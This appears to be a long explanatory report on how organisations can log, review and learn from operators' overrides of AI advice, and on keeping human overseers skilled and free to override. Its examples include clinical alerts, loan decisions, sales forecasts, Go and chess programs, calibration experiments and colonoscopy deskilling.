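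Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, propose that hospital records should link the clinician's exposure to the AI's output, what the clinician did next, and what happened to the patient. Exposure is easy to forget. If a doctor never opened the AI's advice, she didn't override it, and a reviewer who assumes she did will draw the wrong lesson.

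Only overrides need the full entry, but when an operator accepts a recommendation, the organisation should still save the operator's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision. Otherwise reviewers can't find the cases in which an operator was right at first and switched to the AI's wrong answer.

### How to review a batch

1. Draw random samples of overrides, of cases where the operator gave up her own answer for the AI's, and of cases where the two agreed from the start.
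2. Give a reviewer each file as it stood on the day, without the outcome. He makes his own decision and notes how close the case was.
3. Show him the AI's answer and the operator's decision and reason. He then classifies the cause of any disagreement.
4. Reveal the outcome. He may add a second verdict but may not change the first.
5. Send each lesson to someone who can act on it.

Reviewers shouldn't know the outcome at first, because people who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias). A reviewer who knows that a borrower defaulted will notice the one missed payment in the borrower's file and may call the loan careless, even though the reviewer would have approved it too. If an officer correctly approves applicants who each have a 90% chance of repaying, about one in ten will still default.

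| Cause of the disagreement | What the reviewer finds | Who needs the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | The operator knew a relevant fact that the AI lacked. | The model's developers, who may be able to add it |
| AI failure pattern | The AI often errs on this kind of case. | The developers, and operators until the repair works |
| Operator error | She misread the file or gave a fact too much weight. | Whoever trains operators |
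| Differing goals | She and the AI were trying to achieve different things. | The managers who set policy |
| Chance | Either answer was reasonable. | Nobody, unless similar cases accumulate |

### A worked batch

Suppose the lender reviews the untrained loan officer's 1,000 applications, and assume again that it learns every outcome. The officer overrode the AI 70 times, gave up her own answer for the AI's 150 times and agreed with the AI from the start 780 times.

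| Cases | Total | Reviewed | Wrong decisions found | Estimated wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 70 | 14 | 8 | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| Gave up her own answer | 150 | 15 | 3 | 3 × 10 = 30 |
| Agreed from the start | 780 | 20 | 1 | 1 × 39 = 39 |

At ten minutes each, the 49 reviews take about eight hours. The lender would estimate from them that 109 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, close to the true figure of 110, though a real sample would seldom come so close. If the lender had reviewed only overrides, it would have learned about 40 of these mistakes and missed the other 69. It might also have concluded that the officer should defer to the AI more, even though she had already given up 30 right answers by deferring to it.

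The reviewer classifies the 14 overrides as follows, then learns the outcomes.

| Cause | Overrides | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| AI failure pattern | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Operator error | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Differing goals | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Chance | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In all five operator errors, the officer rejected an applicant for changing jobs often, which the AI had already taken into account. One of the five applicants did default. A reviewer who knew that beforehand might have praised the officer's judgement, but her reasoning was as weak as in the other four cases, and training should correct it in the same way.

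In the two cases where their goals differed, the officer was considering all five years of the loan, while the AI predicted repayment only for the first. The log counts both overrides as wrong because the applicants repaid for a year. A manager has to decide which period matters before anyone tells her to stop making such overrides.

Both overrides under "AI failure pattern" concerned people who had been self-employed for less than a year, as did two of the three cases in which the officer wrongly gave up her own answer. Four cases can't establish a pattern, so the reviewer checks the files of the other 56 such applicants. The AI was wrong about 26 of them, or 46%, compared with 10% of all applicants. The lender can now ask the developers to fix the AI. Until then, it can warn its officers about the problem, provided that they do better than the AI on these cases.

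A batch this small is good for finding causes but not for rating the officer. She was right in six of 14 overrides, or 43%, but that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 18% and 71%.

### What hospitals learned from overridden alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, unusual doses and drugs that interact badly. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules, so they are simpler than current AI, but doctors face the same choice of whether to follow or override the advice. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. All five studies that looked for harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

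With a range this wide, a hospital can't assume that its own overrides are mostly good or mostly bad. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, for example, reports that only 85 of 289 overrides of kidney-related alerts were appropriate. Of the 584 prescribers who received such alerts, 40 accounted for almost half of them. A simple random sample would therefore have included many cases from those 40 people but few from each of the others, so a reviewer should also sample by operator.

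*A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts* (McCoy, Waitman and colleagues, 2012) introduced a way to judge the alert and the doctor's response separately. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) applied it to 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. The researchers chose 20 medication alerts that doctors often overrode, so the results don't describe the hospital's alerts in general.

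| | Doctor responded appropriately | Doctor responded inappropriately |
|---|---|---|
| Alert suited the patient | 13 (followed it) | 15 (overrode it) |
| Alert didn't suit the patient | 340 (overrode it) | 8 (followed it) |

Reviewers couldn't judge the response in the other six cases. Doctors were right in 340 of their 355 overrides, an override precision of 96%. But they overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that deserved attention. Park and colleagues suggest that so many irrelevant alerts had made overriding a habit. Anyone who looked only at override precision would have missed how often doctors overrode useful alerts, because those alerts were so rare.

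The hospital's log also recorded many overrides as acceptances. It listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but in at least 155 of those cases the doctor dropped the order when the alert appeared, then prescribed the same drug to the same patient within 48 hours. Reviewers should therefore check what an operator did after the alert, as well as which button she pressed.

Even experts who study the whole file may disagree about whether an override was right. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Park and colleagues' reviewers scored 0.47 on whether alerts were relevant and only 0.28 on whether doctors had responded well. The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed reported 0.79 to 0.97. An organisation should have two people judge some of the same cases independently, and rewrite its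 criteria if they often disagree.

The criteria reviewers use can greatly change the result. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two Saudi hospitals and counted an alert as appropriate if it fired as its rule specified. By that standard, 80% of 307 overridden alerts were appropriate. Park and colleagues asked whether the alert suited the patient, and found that only 7% did. The Saudi reviewers also judged 79% of the overrides appropriate, so in many cases the software worked as designed and the doctor was still right to ignore it.

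### How angry comments exposed broken alerts

At the Boston hospital group Partners HealthCare, a student reading override comments noticed that some doctors sounded furious. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then examined all 120 alert rules with at least ten comments (*Cranky comments*, 2018). They found that 62 were broken, meaning the alert had gone off at least once against its own rule. Another 13 worked as written but did not account for something important in the patient's record.

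One alert warned that patients on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. It also went off when the laboratory entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After the hospital corrected the rule, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another alert recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the software listed that drug under a different class. A third called for blood tests in patients who were using cyclosporine only as eye drops.

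The number of complaints was a poor guide to which rules were faulty. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how often an alert drew a comment, only eight of the top 20 had a fault, fewer than the roughly 12 expected from random selection. When they ranked them by the share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggested frustration, 16 of the top 20 had a fault. The hospital group now sends every comment in a daily email to the team that maintains the alerts, with the angry ones highlighted. This process misses faulty alerts that nobody complains about.

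Larger volumes of comments may need software to summarise them. Vanderbilt University Medical Center collected 85,886 comments in a year. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, had GPT-4 and two physicians summarise the comments on eight alerts. Five experts rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete (3.4 out of 5, against 2.7 for the physicians') and about equally clear and accurate. Current models should do better. But a summary only shows the maintenance team which complaints are common, so someone still has to check the drug list to find an error such as carvedilol being in the wrong class.

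Checking the software will not always explain why overrides have risen. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, 11 of which produced nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of one alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic, but interviews with clinical staff and managers revealed several causes, including that the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear a mask.

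### Forecast value added

Companies that forecast sales have a simpler way to score overrides. Software produces a forecast, and a planner may change it. The company keeps both forecasts and compares them with actual sales. The score, called forecast value added, is the error of the original forecast minus the error of the adjusted one, so a positive score means the planner's change improved the forecast.

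| Planner's change | Untouched forecast | Adjusted forecast | Actual sales | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cut | 1,000 | 700 | 750 | 250 − 50 = +200 |
| Small cut | 1,000 | 960 | 1,010 | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Small rise | 1,000 | 1,050 | 990 | 10 − 60 = −50 |
| Large rise | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,150 | 150 − 250 = −100 |

The planner's four changes add 10 units of accuracy in total, a small average gain, but three of the four reduced accuracy. Without those three, she would have added 200 units. In the last row, she was right that sales would be higher but raised the forecast too far. This change would be recorded as a success in a log that tracked only whether she had moved the forecast in the right direction.

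*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies. At three of them, planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. As in Goodwin and De Baets's later analysis, upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones. Upward changes also went in the wrong direction more often, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

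A planner probably makes a large change because she knows something specific, such as the loss of a big customer, and a small one because the figure looks slightly wrong. A company with results like these could tell planners to adjust a forecast only if they would change it by, say, 10% or more, and to give evidence for any increase. It should choose the threshold using one year's forecasts and test it on the next year's.

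Measuring every change also guards against relying on memorable successes. In Senior Executive's *When AI and Experience Clash* (2026), a manager at the publisher Hachette describes a product launch where AI recommended a small initial stock. Planners expected higher sales because of retailers' commitments and the marketing campaign, and actual sales came much closer to what they expected. This is a plausible example of private information, but one launch doesn't show that planners usually improve on the model, and people are less likely to tell an interviewer about overrides that left them with unsold stock.

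Forecast value added is easier to calculate than the quality of a medical override because the company can score both forecasts against the same sales figure. It can still mislead when stock runs out. If the planner cuts the forecast to 700 and the company makes only 700, it can't sell more, so her forecast may look perfect even though customers wanted 900. The company needs to record when products sell out, then either exclude those weeks from the score or estimate the lost sales.

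### Why many logs are hard to learn from

Operators who have to give a reason for every override soon stop giving real ones. At the two Saudi hospitals, doctors overrode 4.2 million alerts in two and a half years. In 38% of cases, they chose "no overridden reason selected" from the menu, and in another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that they overrode the alert. They typed a reason 13,461 times, but 68% of these entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

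*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) found something similar in Alabama, where doctors overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in a year. Some doctors told the researchers that they expected the alerts and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. Patients' records showed that in 52% of alerts, the patient had already received the same drug after the hospital recorded the allergy, yet doctors gave "allergy information not correct" as the reason in fewer than 1% of overrides. Masud and colleagues think the hospital could safely suppress many of these alerts, though a record that a patient received a drug doesn't prove the patient tolerated it.

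An organisation will learn more from a small set of honest written reasons than from a much larger set of menu choices. It could ask for a written reason in a random tenth of overrides, promise that someone will read each one, and tell operators what changed as a result. When an operator's reason is that they will do something later, reviewers can also check whether it was done. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which concerned high blood pressure in kidney patients, the most common reason for an override was that the doctor would repeat the measurement, and the patient's record should show whether that happened.

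Late outcomes are harder to deal with because the vendor may have replaced the software by the time anyone can score the German radiologists' rejected alerts. Kirchhoff and colleagues note that early results, such as how soon a doctor acted, are easier to link to an AI's advice than deaths or readmissions. But a doctor can act quickly and still be wrong, so reviewers shouldn't treat an early result as proof that a decision was right. They should also record unknown outcomes as unknown, instead of counting every rejected applicant as a correct rejection.

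A log also loses its value if managers use it to punish people. Suppose the lender ranks officers by their number of wrong overrides. The trained officer made 20. She could reduce this to zero by never overriding the AI, but her accuracy would fall from 92.0% to 90.0%. She could also avoid logging an override by changing what she enters, as Riley found some pretrial officers doing with risk scores.

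*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision. Managers may be too quick to see it as carelessness. Reviewers should leave names out of their general reports and give wrong acceptances as much attention as wrong overrides, so that following the AI doesn't become the safe choice for the operator. The organisation can deal with falsified records separately.

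### Using overrides to retrain the model

Developers may want to treat each override as a correction and train the next version of the AI on it. This works only if the operators are right often enough. Before the loan officer is trained, her final decision matches the AI's in 930 of 1,000 cases, so a model trained to copy her decisions would mostly relearn the AI's own answers. She overrides the AI in the other 70 cases, and 40 of those overrides are wrong. A model that copied her perfectly would therefore be right on 89.0% of applicants, down from 90.0%. Copying her decisions after she is trained could raise accuracy to 92.0%, but only if the model had all the information she used.

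A model retrained on overrides often can't learn the real reason for them. Suppose the officer rejects three applicants because they told her in interviews that they were about to lose their jobs. The interviews aren't in the model's data, but all three happen to be teachers, so the new model may learn to score teachers lower. The models that copied the best bail judges also couldn't use information that only the judges had. Developers should either add the missing fact to the model's data, for example by asking every applicant when their contract ends, or leave those cases out of the training set.

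Operators may also blame the system for their own mistakes. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, describe software that plays emergency callers in Nashville and scores trainees on how they handle the call. Trainees could report scoring errors, but in 28% of the reports the software's score was correct. One trainee complained that he had received no credit for verifying an address, but the recording showed that he had asked for it and never confirmed it. Quality staff now check each report against the recording before developers change anything. If the developers had accepted every report, they would have made the training less strict.

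These were complaints about a training system, not overrides of advice, but a lender needs the same kind of check. It should train the model on whether applicants repaid, not on whether an officer disagreed, and use overrides mainly to find cases to investigate. Where no such outcome exists, as with AI-written letters to customers, reviewers can choose the better version without knowing which one came from the operator.

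The lender should retrain the model on accepted recommendations as well as disputed cases. The AI was wrong in 30 of the officer's 70 overrides, or 43%, but in only 10% of all applications, so training on overrides alone would distort how the model assesses ordinary applicants. Before the new version replaces the old one, developers should compare the two on recent cases that weren't used to train either, and check that fixing the errors on new businesses hasn't caused new ones in other applications.

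## Learning from an AI that is better at the task

Suppose the lender buys a new system that is right about 990 of 1,000 applicants, and the untrained loan officer would be right about six of the ten it gets wrong. She still makes 200 mistakes in total, so she and the system disagree about 202 applicants, and she is right about only six of those, or 3%. If she follows the system every time, the lender does well, but she may learn nothing.

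To find out whether people gain knowledge from an AI that outperforms them or only learn to defer to it, researchers have to take the AI away and see whether people's own decisions have improved. Board games make this easy, because professional players train with AI but are not allowed to use it in matches.

### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and in 2017 another program far stronger than any human became publicly available.

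Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to find the best move in each position and to estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the player scored 97 out of 100. They measured each game's novelty by how early a move produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records.

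The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before the new programs, a move that departed from all earlier games was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it was 0.09 points worse.

Much of the gain probably came from better judgement rather than from memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and the rest had still improved. Some of those remaining moves may have been copied from another program that KataGo rates slightly lower. However, players also chose better moves immediately after an opponent had departed from the AI's preferred line. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before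 by move 21, so players in those games could not have memorised the answers.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analyses 749,190 moves by 1,241 professional Go players from 2015 to 2019. Before the AI's public release, the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the AI's best move. Afterwards, the loss was about 30% smaller. Players made fewer large errors, and their worst error in each game reduced their chance of winning by less. The improvement was greatest early in the game. Younger players improved more than older ones, and weaker professionals more than stronger ones.

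AlphaGo may not fully explain how professionals now play Go. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much fights in different parts of the board affect one another. Professionals now sustain more interdependent fights than they used to, closer to the level in games between programs, but this trend began around 2008, well before AlphaGo. Players' error rates still rise as fights accumulate, while the programs' rates seem to stay low, so people have learned to enter complicated positions but not to handle them as well as the programs do.

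Shin et al. and Choi et al. both count any departure from the AI's best move as a loss. Their results show that players learned a lot from the AI, but this measure can't show whether anyone became better at noticing when the AI is wrong, which is the skill an overseer needs.

### What chess computers taught and didn't teach

*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used an older natural experiment to measure learning by players' results against other people. Shops in Western Europe began selling chess computers in 1977, but Soviet players had practically no access to them until 1989. The study used this gap to compare players in the two regions between 1970 and 2000, with data on over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

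Access to chess computers raised players' Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, by about 11 points. That made a player about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent who had no access. The Western advantage appeared after 1977 and disappeared after 1989, as one would expect if the computers caused it. Gaessler and Piezunka knew who could buy a computer but not who used one, so the benefit to players who trained with one was probably larger.

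The benefit went mainly to players who were weaker than the best computer on sale at the time. It was also larger where players had fewer chess events at which to practise against people. But players with access to computers were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunder. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest this is because computers seldom blunder, so people who train against them get little practice at punishing mistakes. They propose that a training program should occasionally make human-like errors, which resembles planting errors to train operators.

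Being good at chess matters less when a player can consult a program during the game. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same players in ordinary tournaments, tournaments where people play with the help of a program, and tournaments between programs. They conclude that adopting AI makes people's traditional chess skills obsolete as a competitive advantage. An operator can usually consult the AI while she works too, so what she learns from it is useful mainly if it helps her check its answers or if she must sometimes work without it.

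### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

Go and chess players mostly learn by studying a program's moves and working out the reasons for themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract the ideas directly. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another and that helps with a task. They searched for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked:

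1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Ideas that matter in these positions are likely to be ones the program learned late in its training.
2. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a set of weights, as many of them zero as possible, that gave positions in the chosen line a higher score than positions in the worse lines. Each such set of weights was a candidate concept.
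3. They tested whether the concept was teachable. They found other positions that fitted it and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had seldom found the right move in such positions. Then they tested that version on the rest. A second copy trained on randomly chosen positions served as a comparison.
4. They tested whether the concept was new. They kept it only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce its weights more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games could.

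The third step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth eliminated 27.1% of those left. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world championship title holders, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions without being given a name or description of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

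| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did no better on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates such an idea. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, which drew a pawn forward to chase it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose without that pawn move, so someone who learned only that AlphaZero sacrifices queens would have learned the wrong lesson.

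Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had four participants and no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster might simply have started looking for strange moves, though the researchers think players this experienced already do so. The method also needs access to the network's internals, which a hospital or lender seldom has for a system it buys.

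### Why it is harder outside games

Gaessler and Piezunka explain why strategy is normally hard to learn. The result comes only after a long series of moves and replies, so it is unclear which moves caused it. Practising in real competition is expensive, and good training partners are scarce. A Go or chess program removes all these obstacles. It scores every move immediately, shows what could follow from a different move, and can play a thousand practice games without harm to anyone. As Choi and colleagues note, the program gives no reasons, but a player can learn a lot by trying different moves and watching the score.

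Outside games, people often learn the outcome of a decision years later or never, as with rejected screening alerts and rejected loans. If a new product fails, the managers can't repeat the launch with a lower price. An AI can solve this shortage of practice by simulating a patient, a court case or a competitor. But the simulation may behave differently from the real thing, and the learner will then learn to do well in the simulation rather than in the real task.

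There is also less reason to trust the AI's score in medicine than in Go. Go players can test a program's evaluation of a position by playing the game to its end, when the winner is clear. A doctor can't test a system's rating of two treatments by giving both to the same patient, so doctors can easily mistake learning to agree with the system for learning medicine. Some medical tasks can be checked almost as well as a game, such as reading old scans for which later biopsies have settled the answer, and these are probably the best place to start.

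### Learning how confident to be

A simpler thing an operator may be able to learn from a strong AI is how confident to be in her own judgement. A person's confidence, like an AI's confidence score, is well calibrated if it matches how often she is right. This matters for overrides because an officer who thinks she is right 95% of the time, but is right only 70% of the time, will contest far too many of the AI's answers.

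In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 people with no medical training estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and were told the correct answer after each one, then judged 100 more and saw an AI's answer after each one. In the final test, they saw neither the correct answers nor the AI's. The AI was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw probabilities corrected to match its accuracy, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

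Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Calibration error hardly changed in the other two groups. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between them.

The likely reason is that the participants were right only about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their first estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%. The corrected AI gave estimates that extreme on over 80% of the cells. This suited its 94% accuracy but made it a bad example for the participants, whose own accuracy justified a level of confidence closer to the cautious version's.

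They learned to be less sure in general but not which cells were hard, even though the probabilities contained that information. An officer who is right about 80% of applicants and says "80% sure" every time is perfectly calibrated, but those ratings don't help the officer decide which disagreements with the AI to contest.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this result. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and, on average, 80% confident. People's confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it when they worked alone again, but their accuracy, about 64%, did not improve. Most were already more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to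 its confidence made their calibration worse. At the start, more confident people were slightly more accurate, but after working with the AI, there was no measurable link between confidence and accuracy.

Both findings could be explained by people copying the AI's general level of confidence. Copying would help when that level is close to their own accuracy and do harm when it is much higher. In Li and colleagues' experiment, telling people immediately whether they were right weakened the effect. An organisation can therefore show each operator her own accuracy next to the AI's confidence, so that she doesn't mistake one for the other. It shouldn't secretly make the AI look less certain, because operators deciding real cases need the accurate figure. The 2026 study also advises keeping that figure available and disclosing any version altered for teaching. Both experiments tested novices in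 a single session, so nobody knows how long the effects last.

### Advice that helps now and advice that teaches

An operator may therefore learn little, or learn the wrong thing, from the display that best supports today's decision. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off mathematically. In its model, an algorithm chooses which tests a doctor runs, and the doctor interprets the results. The algorithm has correct values for how much each test matters. The doctor's own view is partly mistaken, and she corrects her view of a test by using it.

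In their example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor gives them weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, so she greatly overrates the first test, which is also the most informative. If she skips a test, her expected squared error grows by the square of its true weight. If she runs it, the error grows by the square of the gap between her weight and the true one. For the first test:

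skip it: 0.3² = 0.09

run it: (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25

For a single patient, the algorithm should leave out the best test because the doctor would misread it. But she can't learn to read the test without using it. Suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once.

| Error | Tests 2 and 3 only | All three tests |
|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.0925 | 0.2525 |
| Second patient | 0.0900 | 0 |
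| Third patient | 0.0900 | 0 |
| Total | 0.2725 | 0.2525 |

Teaching is worthwhile from the third patient on. If she learned more slowly, so that each use only halved the gap between her weight for the first test and the true weight, it would be worthwhile from the fourth. The answer also depends on how much the algorithm's designer values later decisions compared with the present one. With the fast learner and an endless series of patients, running all three tests is better if each patient's error counts at least 64% as much as the previous patient's.

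Noti and colleagues prove that, in this model, recommending some fixed set of tests every time is always as good as any changing sequence, including a gradual curriculum. That set should be more informative when the designer is more patient or the doctor learns faster. In an emergency, the algorithm should choose tests that suit what the doctor already knows.

The model assumes that the doctor eventually learns the truth about any test she keeps using. This is plausible if she soon finds out whether her diagnoses were right, but much less so otherwise. The model also adds up errors across patients, although the patient harmed by an early error is not the one who benefits from what the doctor learns. A hospital can avoid this by training doctors on old cases with known outcomes and, with real patients, using the display that currently works best.

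### Overseeing a system stronger than the overseer

If wrongly overriding the 99% accurate system is as bad as wrongly deferring to it, the officer needs evidence that favours her answer by more than 33 to 1 before she overrides it. Her own reading of the same file will rarely provide evidence that strong, so her overrides should depend mostly on facts the system doesn't have.

A person can check a much stronger system's answer when it is easier to check than to find. A grandmaster who would never have thought of AlphaZero's queen sacrifice can play through the moves that follow and see that White is better. A hospital manager can confirm that a staff rota leaves no shift empty, even if she could not have devised the rota herself. Other answers allow only a partial check. A doctor can check that a proposed treatment suits the patient's kidneys and doesn't clash with other drugs, but not that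 it is better than every alternative.

For a long-range forecast or a business strategy, the system's track record may be the only thing an organisation can check in time, since even a convincing explanation may not give the real reasons for the answer. The record has to be long to show that errors are rare. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen cases, the organisation can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that disastrous errors happen less than once in 10,000 cases, it would need about 30,000 randomly chosen cases without one. The record is also weak evidence of how the system will handle new kinds of case or how its next version will perform.

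Software can't fully take over deciding when to consult a person. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a program which assigns each case to a person or an AI needs information about where each of them is better. This information has to be more detailed when the person is more expert, and the program can't get it when the person relies on facts the program can't observe. If an applicant tells the officer that he is about to lose his job, the program can't detect that the case should go to her, so she has to be able to step in without being asked.

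Learning from the AI can also make an overseer less useful as a check on it. In the baseline example, the officer is right about 800 of 1,000 applicants, including 60 of the 100 the AI gets wrong. Suppose she studies the AI's answers until she is right about 880 applicants, but picks up its habits and now catches only 30 of its errors. Even if she settled every disagreement correctly, joint accuracy would be 93%, down from a possible 96%.

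These figures are invented, and none of the studies of Go or chess measured this effect. But Choi and colleagues found that professionals' moves came to match the AI's more often, and Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier work on board games in which players came to use fewer patterns. A lender can guard against this by training some of its officers on how past loans turned out, without showing them what the AI recommended.

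## Keeping operators able and free to override

An operator who handles disagreements well at the end of her training may no longer do so a year later. She may get out of practice because the AI does most of the work, or the vendor may replace the system she studied with one that fails in different situations. The AI may produce more than she has time to check. Her employer may make it safer for her to agree with the system than to overrule it.

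### Lost practice

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

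Before they began using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The true decline could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the decline remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

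The study can't show that the AI caused the fall, because other things may have changed between the two periods. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first, and busier doctors may search less carefully. Even with the AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the earlier rate, although trials have generally found that such software raises detection. This suggests lost skill was not the only cause. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept it but paid less attention on days without the AI.

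Whatever the cause, a doctor who finds fewer growths herself is less likely to notice when the AI has missed one. An employer can guard against this by having operators do some of their work without AI. If the lender hides the AI's advice on a random 50 of the untrained loan officer's 1,000 applications, she will make about four or five extra mistakes, because she is right about 80% of applicants alone and 89% with advice. The lender also gets a regular measure of her unaided skill. A hospital may be unwilling to risk extra mistakes with real patients, and could instead use old scans with known results or a simulator. A simulator can also include rare emergencies, which would seldom come up on an ordinary day without AI.

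Operators can practise on every case if they enter their own judgement before the software shows its result, as in the German breast screening system. This works only if they take the first judgement seriously, and an operator who expects the AI to catch her mistakes may rush it. This order isn't possible with colonoscopy software that marks growths on live video.

Working with AI puts trainees' skills at greater risk than experts'. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the skills to take over when it fails. Bainbridge had earlier raised a similar worry about operators who had never run a plant by hand. A lender could have trainees decide a few hundred past applications without AI, and give them access to it only once they reach a set standard. If the AI now handles the easy applications, the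 course must still include them, because trainees who see only hard cases won't learn what a normal one looks like.

### Updates that undo training

A better AI can make a trained operator's decisions worse. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed this in 2019 in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Their participants learned when to distrust a simulated AI, and the researchers then replaced it with a more accurate version. If the new version made mistakes where the old one had been reliable, people and AI together did worse than before.

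The lender could have the same problem. In the earlier example, its AI was right about only 30 of the 60 applicants who had been self-employed for less than a year. The officer was right about 42 of them, so she learned to ignore the AI on this group. Suppose the vendor's update corrects 27 of the AI's 30 errors in this group but introduces 12 new errors among other applicants, where she has learned to follow the AI.

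| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI right on new businesses | 30 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| AI right on everyone else | 870 of 940 | 858 of 940 |
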